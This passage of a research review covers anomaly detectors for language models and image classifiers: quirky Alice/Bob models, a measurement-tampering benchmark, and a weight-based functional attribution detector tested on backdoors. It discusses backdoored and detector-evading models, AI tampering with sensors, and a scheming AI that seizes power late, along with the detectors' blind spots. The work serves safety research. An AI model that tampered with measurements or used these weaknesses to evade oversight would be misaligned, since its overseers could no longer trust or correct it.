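The second input is closer to the centre in straight-line distance but gets the higher anomaly score. Each of its values is common, only one standard deviation from average, but the two rarely occur together. A detector that checked the two features separately would score the first input as more unusual.

In a language model, the features usually come from the residual stream, a list of thousands of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. The detector can fit a separate Gaussian at each layer and combine the distances into one score. If there are fewer trusted examples than features, the trusted data don't vary in some directions, and the covariance matrix has no inverse. Johnston and colleagues handled this in one of their detectors by discarding those directions, so that detector misses any anomaly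 that shows up only there.

A single Gaussian also assumes that the trusted examples form one cluster. If they form two, a point halfway between them can get a low score even though no trusted example is near it. The researchers also tried a scoring rule called the local outlier factor, which avoids this problem by comparing how densely trusted examples surround the new input with how densely they surround that input's nearest neighbours.

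### Other features and the use of a batch

Some of the information in a network's activations may have no effect on its answer, so EleutherAI also tried features based on attribution, which estimate how much each part of the network contributes to the answer. For each attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text), the method estimates how the gap between the scores for "Yes" and "No" would change if the head's output were replaced by its average.

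Rerunning the model for every head would be slow, so the method estimates the change in the gap by multiplying the change in the head's output by the gradient of the gap. If the replacement would change two numbers in the output by −1 and −2, and their gradients are 0.5 and 0.25, the estimated change in the gap is $-1 \times 0.5 - 2 \times 0.25 = -1$. The estimates for all the heads in a layer form a list that any of the scoring rules can use.

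A variant called probe shift estimates how such replacements would affect a probe trained to predict the model's answers. Johnston and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which describe the network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. One score counts the features that are active on the new input but were never active on the trusted set. In the building-site network, this score would flag the photograph that activates feature B, provided the dictionary contained that feature.

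Two other detectors did not use a Gaussian. One was a probe trained to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements. The other inserted a suggestion that the answer was "no", repeated the question and measured how much the model's answer shifted.

All of these can work online, one question at a time. The offline detectors also use the whole batch of unlabelled test questions. The most successful was the quantum entropy score, adapted from a defence against backdoors. It first rescales the data so that the trusted examples have a variance of 1 in every direction, then looks for directions in which the test questions vary more than that. The score combines the Mahalanobis distance with the distance along the direction where this excess variance is greatest.

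To see why a batch helps, suppose there are 1,000 independent directions, each with a variance of 1, and Bob's questions are shifted by 4 along one of them. The squared Mahalanobis distance sums the squared deviations along all 1,000 directions. It averages 1,000 on Alice's questions and 1,016 on Bob's, with a standard deviation of about 45 for both, so the AUROC is only about 0.60. But if half the test questions are Bob's, the test data have a variance of 5 along the shifted direction and 1 along the others. A detector can therefore find the shifted direction without labels, and distance along it alone gives an AUROC above 0.99.

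This works because Bob's questions are common in the test. If only one question in 1,000 were Bob's, the variance along the shifted direction would be about 1.016, which would be hard to notice. The anomalies also have to resemble one another. EleutherAI notes that Bob has a single way of answering, which may make the offline problem easier, and that a batch might not help if each anomaly were of a new type. The offline results therefore apply to frequent anomalies of one kind, and a rare attempt to evade oversight could be very different.

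### New names for Alice and Bob

A detector could do well on the original tasks just by noticing the name in the prompt, so the researchers made a harder version. It uses 16 names like Alice, for which the model should answer correctly, and 16 like Bob, for which it should follow Bob's rule. The trusted set includes only four of the Alice-like names. The test questions use the other 12 and 12 of the Bob-like names, so a detector can no longer identify anomalies just by flagging unfamiliar names.

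EleutherAI found that the 2023 probe method did significantly worse with the new names. Johnston and colleagues made the same comparison using the Mahalanobis distance on the activations of the language model Mistral 7B. Detection improved only on modular addition. On the other tasks it was the same or worse, and in many cases much worse. They think this supports their suspicion that earlier detectors had relied on the names.

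That is probably part of the explanation, but the new version also changed the normal test questions. Alice's hard questions now contain names the detector hasn't seen, which may raise their anomaly scores even if the detector never relied on the name "Alice". Scoring the same hard questions once with the four trusted names and once with the twelve new ones would measure this effect.

The new names don't remove every shortcut either. The model has to recognise whether a name is Alice-like or Bob-like before it can choose a rule, and a detector might react to that recognition. That would still be detecting something about the mechanism, but the detector might not work on a model that switches rules for a less obvious reason.

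### Scores by task

Johnston and colleagues tested Mistral 7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on the version with new names. The table gives AUROC after combining scores across layers. The first two columns of scores come from EleutherAI's update on Mistral, and the others come from Johnston and colleagues. "Distance" is the Mahalanobis distance on activations, "attribution" is the local outlier factor on attribution features, and "batch" is the quantum entropy score on activations.

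| Task | Mistral, distance | Mistral, attribution | Mistral, batch | Llama, distance | Llama, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 0.975 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 0.900 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.964 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | – | 0.966 | – | 1.000 | 1.000 |
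| Population | 1.000 | 0.909 | 1.000 | 0.491 | 0.538 |
| Hemisphere | 0.988 | 0.853 | 1.000 | 0.517 | 0.622 |
| NLI | 0.568 | 0.925 | 0.814 | 0.532 | 0.571 |
| Sentiment | 0.687 | 0.434 | 0.975 | 0.541 | 0.789 |
| SciQ | 0.595 | 0.642 | 0.637 | 0.365 | 0.386 |

The averages are misleading. Llama's average for the distance score is 0.741, but it averages 0.993 on the arithmetic tasks and 0.489 on the other five, where random scores would do about as well. Testing only on arithmetic would make the problem look nearly solved.

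Access to a batch raised the average from 0.871 to 0.936 for Mistral and from 0.741 to 0.791 for Llama. Most of Mistral's gain came from sentiment and NLI. Johnston and colleagues report a lower online average, 0.816, for what appears to be the same Mistral detector, which would make the advantage of a batch look larger. Neither source explains why the two online averages differ.

The rephrasing method scored 0.506 on average, and the misconception probe 0.642. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier used a similar probe to catch "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. Johnston and colleagues found the misconception probe much less effective on quirky models. They had expected misconceptions to suit Bob's faulty rules better than the examples of deception used in the earlier work.

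No detector was best on every task. Attribution did far better than distance on NLI but clearly worse on hemisphere. Putting both sets of features into one Mahalanobis distance gave 0.468 on NLI, worse than using either set alone. Averaging the two anomaly scores gave 0.909 on NLI but reduced the hemisphere result from 0.988 to 0.851. None of the combinations EleutherAI tried had a higher average than distance alone.

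A defender would need labelled anomalies to know which detector and which layer to choose for a new task. On the population task, Mistral's distance score averages 0.635 across individual layers but reaches 1.000 when the layers are combined. EleutherAI also reports results for the layer with the highest average AUROC across tasks, but finding that layer requires knowing which test questions are Bob's.

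Llama's 0.365 on SciQ means the detector usually gives Alice's questions higher anomaly scores than Bob's. Reversing the score would help, but nothing in the trusted data shows when to reverse it.

### Explanations tested and explanations suggested

Johnston and colleagues tested one possible explanation experimentally, by changing the names. For most of the others, they looked for correlations across tasks or offered suggestions.

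They measured how far apart Alice's and Bob's questions are in the model's activations by dividing the squared distance between the two averages by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. SciQ was the main exception. This fits how distance detectors work, but it doesn't explain why the model separates Alice's questions from Bob's on some tasks and not others.

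Detectors that look different often succeeded and failed on the same tasks. Results for the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those for the local outlier factor on the same activations, and 0.99 with those from counting new autoencoder features. The correlation with the local outlier factor on attribution features was 0.60. Finding different features therefore seems more promising than using a more sophisticated scoring rule on the same activations, although combining existing features has not worked.

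Johnston and colleagues also measure quirkiness, which is how much the model's answers change when the same question carries the other character's name. Where detectors did poorly on Llama, its quirkiness was generally low. A model that answers nearly the same way for both characters may have no anomaly to detect. Johnston and colleagues say they excluded cases where the model hadn't learned Bob's rule, but their tables include some they list as failures, such as Llama on hemisphere and SciQ. The low scores in those cases are weak evidence against the detectors.

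Low quirkiness can't fully explain the detection results. Llama learned to behave differently on population and sentiment, but its online distance scores on both were still close to chance. Mistral had low quirkiness on modular addition, yet detection worked very well.

Over 99% of SciQ's trusted questions have the answer "true", and over 99% of its test questions have the answer "false", so even Alice's test questions look different from the trusted ones. Johnston and colleagues suggest that this shift may contribute to the poor results. But such a shift doesn't always make detectors fail. The population task has an equally extreme shift in its normal questions, and Mistral's detectors do very well on that task.

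Detection was worse on Llama, the more capable of the two models. Johnston and colleagues suggest that training on more text may make anomalies harder to detect, but two models are too few to establish a trend. In a different setting, Bai and colleagues (2022) had found that larger models made anomaly detection easier.

EleutherAI also looked for the part of the network that switches between the two characters. For pairs of prompts that differed only in the name, it estimated the effect of replacing activity from one prompt with activity from the other. On several tasks, a connection between two late layers played a large role. The attribution detectors couldn't have found this connection because they examined only attention heads, and it links two components of another kind. The experiment requires known anomalies, so it can't serve as a detector.

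This is some evidence that a specific part of the network helps select the rule. EleutherAI suggests that the model might compute both characters' answers on every question and choose between them at the end. Alice's and Bob's questions might then activate mostly the same features but differ in which ones affect the answer. This could explain why attribution sometimes works when activations don't, but nobody has tested it on these models.

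### Tampering with measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents a related benchmark from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. An AI tampers with measurements if it makes the observations look good when the underlying reality is not good. The robber in ARC's example does the same by interfering with the cameras.

As Johnston and colleagues describe it, the benchmark contains several kinds of generated stories, with questions about what happened in them. Each example has a true outcome and an outcome measured by a fallible rule. The two are known to agree in the trusted set. Detectors must find the false measurements in the test set and are scored by AUROC. The methods include using probes on the model's internal activity and training the model further, both with only trusted examples.

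The two benchmarks therefore define anomalies slightly differently. A correct result from a faulty rule counts as an anomaly in the quirky benchmark but not in the tampering benchmark. A detector that finds errors by recovering the truth from the model's activations could do well on the tampering benchmark without flagging Bob's correct answers in the quirky one.

The detectors tested on quirky models don't seem to rely on the models' wrong answers. On Mistral, the online distance score has an average AUROC of 0.828 on questions where the characters Alice and Bob agree and 0.790 where they disagree. A detector that reacted mainly to wrong answers should do much better where they disagree.

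The benchmarks also differ in what the model has learned. Mallen and colleagues trained their models on Alice's correct answers, so each model had a chance to learn the truth that Bob's rule ignores. Redwood's benchmark doesn't train the model on the true outcomes, which Mallen and colleagues say makes it less like supervising a capable model. This omission also makes failures harder to interpret, because a probe can't recover a fact that the model never learned.

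Erik Jenner wrote in 2024 that most methods tried on the tampering benchmark were fairly simple and that better ones probably existed. He gave "Function correctness" as an example of a difficult task. He wanted more such tasks, provided there were strong reasons to think they could be solved in principle, so that failure would count heavily against the whole approach. Redwood had no concrete plans for follow-up work at the time.

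Jenner also thought that real cases might offer more information than the benchmark does. An AI may sometimes fail when it tries to tamper with measurements, and its failed attempts would be valuable examples for a detector. It is also an open question whether an AI would learn to stop tampering if developers used a detector in training, or would learn to tamper in ways that the detector misses.

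### Planted faults as stand-ins for natural ones

Researchers who test detectors on these benchmarks hope to learn about faults that nobody planted. They disagree less about whether planted faults are artificial than about how much that matters.

Bob's rules are at least plausible mistakes. On the NLI task, he judges sentences by whether they contain a negation word. Earlier researchers found that human annotators had unintentionally introduced this regularity into a real dataset, so a model could learn the same shortcut from that data without anyone intending it to. However, making the model's use of the shortcut depend on a name is artificial.

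A model with a natural version of this fault might rely on negation words for easy and hard questions alike. On the easy questions, this shortcut could happen to agree with the truth, so people would put those questions in the trusted set. The shortcut would then be part of the normal mechanism, and the mechanism would not change when the shortcut gave a wrong answer. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that their quirky models don't represent a model that never tracks the truth but departs from it only on questions people can't check.

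Training a fault into a model may also make the fault unusually easy to find. The researchers used a visible word to tell the model which rule to use, and the model had many examples to learn the distinction from. Jenner makes a similar point about backdoors. An attacker explicitly trains a backdoored model to misbehave, while the main worry about a scheming model is that it will misbehave for the first time after deployment.

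This difference affects which defences make sense. Further training on trusted data is a decent way to remove a backdoor, because it may overwrite the attacker's changes. It would do little against a scheming model if the trusted data are its ordinary training data, since the model already behaves well on them. A benchmark of planted backdoors could therefore favour a defence that is of little use against scheming.

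Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. Mallen and colleagues deliberately changed their models very little, and Alice and Bob answer the same kinds of questions in the same format. An AI that tampered with several sensors might have to carry out a long and unfamiliar computation, which could be easier to detect. There is no general reason to expect results on planted faults to be too optimistic, although the visible names make that likely here.

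Planted faults are practical for testing detectors because researchers know where the faults are. Jenner thinks benchmarks with known answers are much easier to build for anomaly detection than for the broader task of understanding a network, and he notes that such benchmarks have been extremely useful elsewhere in machine learning.

Because performance varied so much between tasks, Johnston and colleagues expect further systematic changes on real tasks, possibly including a fall to chance. They think testing whether a detector will work in a real case requires a benchmark closer to that case. Their data support this view, since even replacing Mistral with Llama reduced the distance score on the population task from nearly perfect to chance.

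The failures seem more informative than the successes. If a detector can't distinguish Bob's sentiment rule from Alice's when the prompt contains a simple trigger, there is little reason to trust it with a subtler fault. A perfect score on arithmetic shows only that a network can leave a clear trace when it changes rules.

Jenner suggests several tests that rely less on planted faults. One would take two mechanisms that a pretrained model already has and treat one as anomalous. Others would use misleading correlations that stop holding in new data, or adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model give the wrong answer. In these cases, nobody trained the model to produce the specific failure.

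EleutherAI tested detectors on adversarial examples in an exploratory experiment with image classifiers. The Mahalanobis distance on activations detected altered images in an ordinary classifier with an AUROC of around 0.8, depending on the layer. On a classifier trained to resist such attacks, it did no better than chance, and an attribution method did only slightly better. EleutherAI didn't test whether an attacker could also design the images to evade the detector. The experiment is too small to settle the dispute, but as with the quirky models, a simple detector worked well on one network and failed on another.

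Tests of this kind provide less certainty than planted faults. A reader of Jenner's post suggested searching for a string of text that makes a language model answer "170" to any arithmetic question. Jenner agreed that the model would intuitively be giving this answer for an unusual reason, because the answer no longer depends on the question. But if 170 is the correct answer, it is hard to know how much the unusual mechanism contributed to it. Wrong answers are clearer examples, although Jenner thought they might also be much easier to detect.

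## A 2026 detector that compares new inputs with trusted examples through the weights

Most of the detectors tested on quirky models look for unusual patterns in a network's activations, and such latent-space detectors can be evaded. At ICML 2026, Keenan and colleagues presented a detector that uses the weights instead. Their method, functional attribution, measures how far a network's behaviour on trusted examples accounts for its behaviour on a new input, through the weights that both depend on.

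In the building-site network, slightly damaging the weights used to recognise a guard rail would lower the network's confidence in "safe" on every trusted photograph with a closed rail. It would hardly change the confidence on the photograph with the ladder and the crate, where "safe" comes from feature B. Damaging feature B's weights would lower the confidence on that photograph and hardly change it on the trusted ones. A detector can therefore make many small random changes to the weights and check whether the network's confidence on a new input rises and falls with its confidence on the trusted ones.

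### From influence functions to random changes in the weights

The method builds on influence functions, which statisticians use to estimate how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Let $\ell_i$ be the model's loss on example $i$, a number that is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. The classical estimate of the example's influence on some other quantity $\phi$, such as the loss on a new input, is

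$$-\nabla\phi^{T} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_i.$$

The gradients $\nabla\phi$ and $\nabla\ell_i$ give the rates at which $\phi$ and $\ell_i$ change as the weights change. The Hessian matrix $H$ describes how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction. In a large network, the loss has no curvature in many directions, so $H$ has no inverse. $H$ is also too big to compute.

In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoid the inverse by considering a distribution of weights around the trained ones. The influence of example $i$ on the average of $\phi$ over this distribution is exactly $-\text{Cov}(\ell_i, \phi)$. The sign is negative because counting an example more heavily lowers its loss, along with any other loss that tends to move with it. When they retrained small image classifiers on random subsets of the data, this method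 predicted the results about as well as the best classical approximation. It did worse on a small language model, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling the weights properly.

The same covariance can be used to compare any two inputs, whether or not the network trained on them. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, show that the covariance is zero if the two losses depend on entirely separate weights. They tested this on a small transformer that had learned addition and division modulo 97, with different symbols for each operation. Covariances were close to zero between an addition and a division problem, and much larger between two problems of the same kind. They did not know whether the network used separate weights for the two operations, so the result is consistent with the theory but doesn't confirm it.

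Keenan and colleagues turn this comparison into a detector:

1. Split the trusted inputs into a sampling set and a reference set.
2. Start from the trained weights $w^*$ and take many small steps. Each step adds random noise, pulls the weights towards values with a low loss on the sampling set, and pulls them back towards $w^*$.
3. After each step, record the loss on every reference example and on the new input. The "correct" answer for each is whatever the original network answered, so the detector needs no labels.
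4. Measure how closely the new input's losses move with those of each reference example, and combine the results into one number. A low number means the input is anomalous.

The steps are designed to sample weights from the distribution

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left(-\beta L(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\right),$$

where $L$ is the total loss on the sampling set. The number $\beta$ controls how strongly sampling favours weights that work well on trusted data, and $\gamma$ controls how closely it stays to $w^*$. The neighbourhood-averaging defence in the backdoor game also samples functions near the given one, but it checks whether they agree on a single output, so its theorem doesn't cover this detector.

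### Correlation and aggregation

For a new input $x$ and a reference example $z$, the basic quantity is $\text{Cov}(\ell_x, \ell_z)$ over the sampled weights. As Kreer and colleagues point out, inputs with very variable losses can dominate raw covariances. Keenan and colleagues therefore normally use the correlation,

$$\rho(x,z) = \frac{\text{Cov}(\ell_x, \ell_z)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(\ell_x)\,\text{Var}(\ell_z)}},$$

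which lies between −1 and 1 however much either loss varies.

The simplest way to combine the correlations with hundreds or thousands of reference examples is to take their mean. But a cat photograph may have little in common with trusted photographs of lorries, so a second version averages the correlations within each class and keeps the highest average.

A third version also works class by class but replaces correlation with the concordance coefficient, which penalises differences in how widely the two losses vary and in their averages. Suppose two losses have a correlation of 1, but one varies three times as widely, with variances of 1 and 9. If their averages are equal, their concordance is $2 \times 3/(1+9) = 0.6$. If the averages differ by 2, it drops to $6/14$, or about 0.43. Penalising these differences is useful because the loss on backdoored inputs tends to change more when the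 weights change. Keenan and colleagues suggest that backdoors may be more fragile than the features a network uses for natural images.

### The argument from flat directions

Keenan and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for why anomalies should have low correlations. It has four premises:

1. Over the small range of weights that the detector samples, each loss changes roughly in proportion to the change in the weights, so its gradient describes it well.
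2. The sampled weights follow a bell curve centred on $w^*$, with covariance matrix $\Sigma = (\beta H + \gamma I)^{-1}$, where $H$ is now the Hessian of the loss on trusted data. They therefore vary little in sharp directions, where changes quickly damage performance on trusted data, and more in flat directions, where changes barely affect it.
3. The losses on trusted and other normal inputs depend mainly on the sharp directions.
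4. The losses on anomalous inputs depend mainly on the flat directions. The network doesn't use the anomalous mechanism on trusted data, so changing the weights behind it should have little effect there.

The first two premises give the approximation

$$\text{Cov}(\ell_x,\ell_z) \approx \nabla\ell_x^{T}\,\Sigma\,\nabla\ell_z.$$

If one gradient lies entirely in sharp directions and the other entirely in flat ones, the right-hand side is provably zero, because each direction of $H$ contributes separately to the product.

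Suppose there are only two weight directions, with curvatures 100 and 0, and $\beta = \gamma = 1$. The variance of the sampled weights is then $1/101$ in the first direction and 1 in the second. Let the trusted example's gradient be $(1, 0)$.

| Gradient of the new input | Covariance with the trusted example | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.0099 | 1 |
| (1, 0.1) | 0.0099 | 0.71 |
| (1, 1) | 0.0099 | 0.10 |
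| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The first three inputs have the same covariance with the trusted example because they all depend equally on the sharp direction. Their correlations differ because the second and third also depend on the flat direction, where the weights vary much more. An input that depends equally on both directions has a correlation of only about 0.10 with the trusted example. A detector based on correlation can therefore flag an input that uses an anomalous mechanism even when it also uses the normal one.

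The size of this effect depends on the settings. With $\beta = 100$ and $\gamma = 10{,}000$, the variance in the flat direction is only twice that in the sharp one, and the input with gradient $(1, 1)$ has a correlation of 0.58.

### How well the premises hold

Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that the second premise is not strictly true. In real neural networks, many weight settings compute the same function, so the bell curve is only a guide to intuition.

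The premise is also that $w^*$ is a minimum of the loss on trusted data, where the gradients of the trusted examples add up to zero. By the formula above, any new input's covariances with the trusted examples then also add up to zero, even if the input is normal. The average correlation can still be high if a few trusted examples with large gradients balance many with small ones, but the theory doesn't show that this happens.

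Keenan and colleagues tested the third and fourth premises, which are claims about what networks learn, on a network small enough for them to compute the full Hessian. It had about 12,500 weights and classified shrunken images of handwritten digits. They first trained it on clean images, then added a backdoor. They needed the 208 sharpest directions to account for 90% of the gradient's squared length on clean images, and the 1,605 sharpest for backdoored images. The weight change that installed the backdoor also lay mostly in flat directions.

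This supports the premises, though the order of training may have helped. A network that already classifies digits well has to learn the backdoor without losing that ability, which pushes the change towards directions that don't affect clean images. A network trained on the backdoor from the start might store it differently.

They also derive a condition for successful detection, $R^2 A > 1$. $R$ measures how much more the trusted gradients overlap with clean gradients than with anomalous ones, and $A$ measures how much more the anomalous gradients depend on flat directions than the clean ones do. The condition is equivalent to clean inputs correlating more strongly with trusted ones than anomalies do, so it isn't an independent reason to expect detection to work. $R^2A$ is the square of the ratio between the two correlations. In the small network it was 1.15, so the predicted correlation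 was only about 7% higher for clean inputs. For the gradient $(1,1)$ in the table it would be 102. The real gap in the small network was probably wider, because the calculation assumes that all gradients point the same way, and backdoored gradients were less well aligned with trusted ones.

Other work also finds rarely used mechanisms in flat directions. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, split a language model's weights into components and ranked them by the curvature of the loss, averaged over a large sample of text. The model relied more on the flat components for memorised passages. The loss on a single memorised passage can be very sensitive to changes in the weights, but the sensitive direction differs from passage to passage, so the average over many texts is nearly flat in these directions. This could also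 explain how the loss on a backdoored input can jump while the losses on trusted inputs barely change.

But models also use flat directions for normal tasks. When Merullo and colleagues removed the flattest components, the model got worse at arithmetic and recalling facts, but not at logical reasoning or finding facts in a given text. If a trusted set contains little arithmetic, the detector might flag an ordinary sum for the same reason that it flags a backdoor.

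The choice of trusted data also matters because a backdoor that is flat with respect to clean data could be sharp with respect to data that contain its trigger. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) reports that corrupted examples in a training set can show high curvature.

### Anomalies that reuse normal machinery

The proof covers only gradients that don't overlap, but real mechanisms share weights. In the building-site network, features A and B both feed the final step that outputs "safe", so changing that step affects both kinds of photograph.

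In the two-direction example, an input with gradient $(1, t)$ has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{1+101t^2}$ with the trusted example, which is 0.89 at $t = 0.05$. Normal inputs don't correlate perfectly with one another either, so such an anomaly could easily go undetected. At $t = 0$, the correlation is 1, and the method can't distinguish the input from the trusted example.

This limit applies to a model that runs the same deliberation on every input and reaches a different conclusion only once, like the AI in Filan's example that waits until day 50 to seize power. Its answer on day 50 might depend on nearly the same weights as its earlier answers. None of the experiments test whether the losses would still move apart in that case.

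### Results on image backdoors

Keenan and colleagues tested the detector on ready-made backdoored image classifiers from BackdoorBench, a public benchmark. They used seven attacks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and six of these on each of three other datasets. In the main test, 5% of the training images were poisoned, and every attack was designed to make the network choose the same target class.

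The benchmark's measure is the defence effectiveness rating. If a defence reduces the attack's success rate by $\Delta_{\text{ASR}}$ and the network's accuracy on clean images by $\Delta_{\text{acc}}$, its rating is

$$\frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{acc}}) + 1}{2}.$$

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. The table gives average ratings, and its "best earlier defence" is whichever of seven earlier defences did best on each dataset.

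| Dataset | Best earlier defence | Mean correlation | Best class average | Concordance | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.931 | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.878 | 0.862 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.896 | 0.976 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.863 | 0.784 | 0.831 | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| All 25 combinations | 0.833 | 0.890 | 0.910 | 0.928 | 0.972 |

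The concordance version scored 0.93, against 0.83 for STRIP, the earlier defence with the highest overall average. Keenan and colleagues report a p-value of 0.026 for this difference, but they chose the best of three versions after seeing the results. A simple correction for that choice would raise the p-value to 0.078. The earlier defences were also much less consistent, with one ranging from 0.12 to 0.92 on CIFAR-10 alone.

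The offline version compares the test images with one another and with the trusted images. It converts correlations into distances, makes a low-dimensional map and scores each test image by its distance from the nearest trusted images. It had the highest average on every dataset, but nearly half of the test images were backdoored, so it had many similar anomalies to group together.

Some individual results were poor. Against the BPP attack on Tiny-ImageNet, the mean and the best class average both scored 0.500, no better than doing nothing. The concordance version scored 0.765, while an earlier defence scored 0.999. Against one attack on traffic signs, the concordance version scored 0.839 and STRIP scored 0.996.

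A rating of 0.93 is also less reassuring than it sounds. If the attack always succeeds and the network is otherwise always right, the rating equals 1 minus the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, so a detector rated 0.93 could miss 7% of triggers and flag 7% of normal images. Keenan and colleagues also set each detector's threshold where its rating was highest, which requires knowing which images are backdoored. They did the same for the two earlier defences that score individual inputs, so the comparison with STRIP is fair. They ran the other five defences, which repair the network or its training, with default settings.

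A rule that ignores mechanisms can also rate highly on this measure. On CIFAR-10, rejecting every image that the network assigns to the target class would stop the attack but also reject about a tenth of the clean images, which gives a rating of around 0.95. On CIFAR-100 the rating would be above 0.99. A defender wouldn't know the target class, and there is no sign that the detector uses this shortcut. In one CIFAR-10 network, clean and backdoored images formed separate groups even within the target class. Reporting AUROC within that class for all 25 combinations would better test whether the detector responds to the mechanism.

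Detection became much harder when fewer training images were poisoned. With 0.1% poisoned, the best online version averaged 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best earlier defence and 0.70 for the offline version. Part of this drop may come from the measure, because even a perfect defence scores 0.65 if an attack works only 30% of the time.

### Results on language models

For the language tests, Keenan and colleagues trained backdoors into Gemma 2, a model with about two billion parameters, and repeated the simplest test on Llama 3.1 8B. In the simple case, a tag in the prompt makes the model give a fixed hostile reply. In the complex case, the model gives that reply when a short biography indicates that the user is a software engineer. A third model has the simple backdoor and was also trained to evade latent-space detectors. The table gives AUROC for mean correlation and for the best of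 four latent-space detectors.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best latent-space detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma, 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma, 4,096 training examples | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama, 4,096 training examples | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Complex, Gemma | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Trained to evade, Gemma | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

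The differences are largest where the latent-space detectors perform poorly. When the model has to infer the user's job from the text, Mahalanobis distance does little better than chance, while functional attribution is nearly perfect. The result on the evasive model shows that a backdoor that evades one kind of detector can still be caught by another, though nobody trained that model to evade functional attribution.

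These tests are easier than the original problem in one respect, because the backdoored models' outputs don't look ordinary. The models give the same hostile sentence every time, and the researchers left out inputs on which a model didn't behave as intended, so a search for that sentence would catch every case in the table. Functional attribution measures the loss on the model's reply, so it may be responding partly to the unusual reply rather than to the mechanism that produced it.

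A test on a quirky model avoids this problem, because Alice and Bob both answer "True" or "False". With a trusted set of Alice's addition questions, the offline version separated Bob's questions from Alice's perfectly. But the test used the two original names, and its questions were of the same difficulty as the trusted ones. Addition is also one of the easiest tasks, and Johnston and colleagues got a perfect score on it with Mahalanobis distance, even with new names. Tests on population, sentiment and SciQ, where their detectors did badly on Llama, would be more informative.

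### Other kinds of anomaly

Keenan and colleagues describe their evidence on other anomalies as preliminary. On an image classifier without a backdoor, the offline version detected adversarial examples with an AUROC between 0.88 and 0.98, depending on the attack. In a language model with two backdoors, the inputs that triggered each backdoor formed a separate group, and both groups were separate from normal inputs. This separation could help an investigator tell whether a set of flagged inputs has one cause or several.

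They also changed the method to track all the network's output probabilities and tested whether it can recognise images from outside the training distribution. For images fairly similar to the training data, the concordance version had an AUROC of 0.865 on CIFAR-10, against 0.906 for the best existing method. For very different images, the offline version was slightly better than the existing methods on CIFAR-10 and clearly better on CIFAR-100.

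It isn't clear that a detector of mechanistic anomalies should do well on this test, because a network can process an unfamiliar input, like the snowy building site, in the usual way. The benchmark counts every unfamiliar image as an anomaly and doesn't record how the network processed it.

### Settings, contamination and cost

Keenan and colleagues varied the detector's settings on one CIFAR-10 network with one attack. Performance was stable over a wide range of $\beta$ and $\gamma$, especially when $\gamma$ was above 1,000. With only 50 trusted images, the best-class-average version had an AUROC of 0.988, and using more than 250 brought little improvement. Results were unstable with fewer than 100 samples of the weights but stabilized after about 250.

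They also contaminated the trusted set.

| Contamination of the trusted set | Mean correlation | Best class average | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.997 | 0.968 |
| 1% with the same trigger | 0.979 | 0.988 | 0.963 |
| 5% with the same trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 | 0.908 |
| 5% with a different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 | 0.966 |
| Strong random noise on every image | 0.985 | 0.717 | 0.933 |

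The same trigger did much more harm than a different one, as expected if the detector compares mechanisms. It affected the best-class-average version most, probably because the network puts all the contaminated images in the target class. At 5% contamination, 125 of the 2,500 trusted images are contaminated, and they would make up about a third of the trusted images in that class. Even so, the detector tolerates contamination better than ARC's rule, which can miss an anomaly entirely if its share of the trusted behaviour exceeds $\varepsilon$. Strong random noise harmed the best-class-average version even more than the same trigger, but did not affect mean correlation.

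The detector's main practical drawback is that it is slow, because the network has to process every input again for each sample of the weights. With 2,000 samples, it took 0.12 seconds per image, compared with 0.003 seconds for STRIP. Using 250 samples would cut this to about 0.015 seconds. With 1,000 samples, it took 12 seconds per input on Gemma and 26 on Llama, while latent-space detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. These times also depend on many inputs sharing each sample of the weights. If inputs arrived one at a time, the operator would have to store the altered weights or generate them again.

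Keenan and colleagues suggest screening inputs with a low-compute latent-space detector set to a low threshold, then running their own detector only on the inputs it flags. This would save a lot of computation, but their detector would never check an anomaly that the first one missed. Combining the two this way would therefore lose much of the benefit that functional attribution showed on the evasive model.

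### How far benchmark results carry over

Evaluations of earlier backdoor defences give some idea of how these results might carry over to other settings. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on such defences from leading security and AI conferences. They found that 73% of the defences were evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, a much larger collection of more varied images. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence, and only around 5% reported running time.

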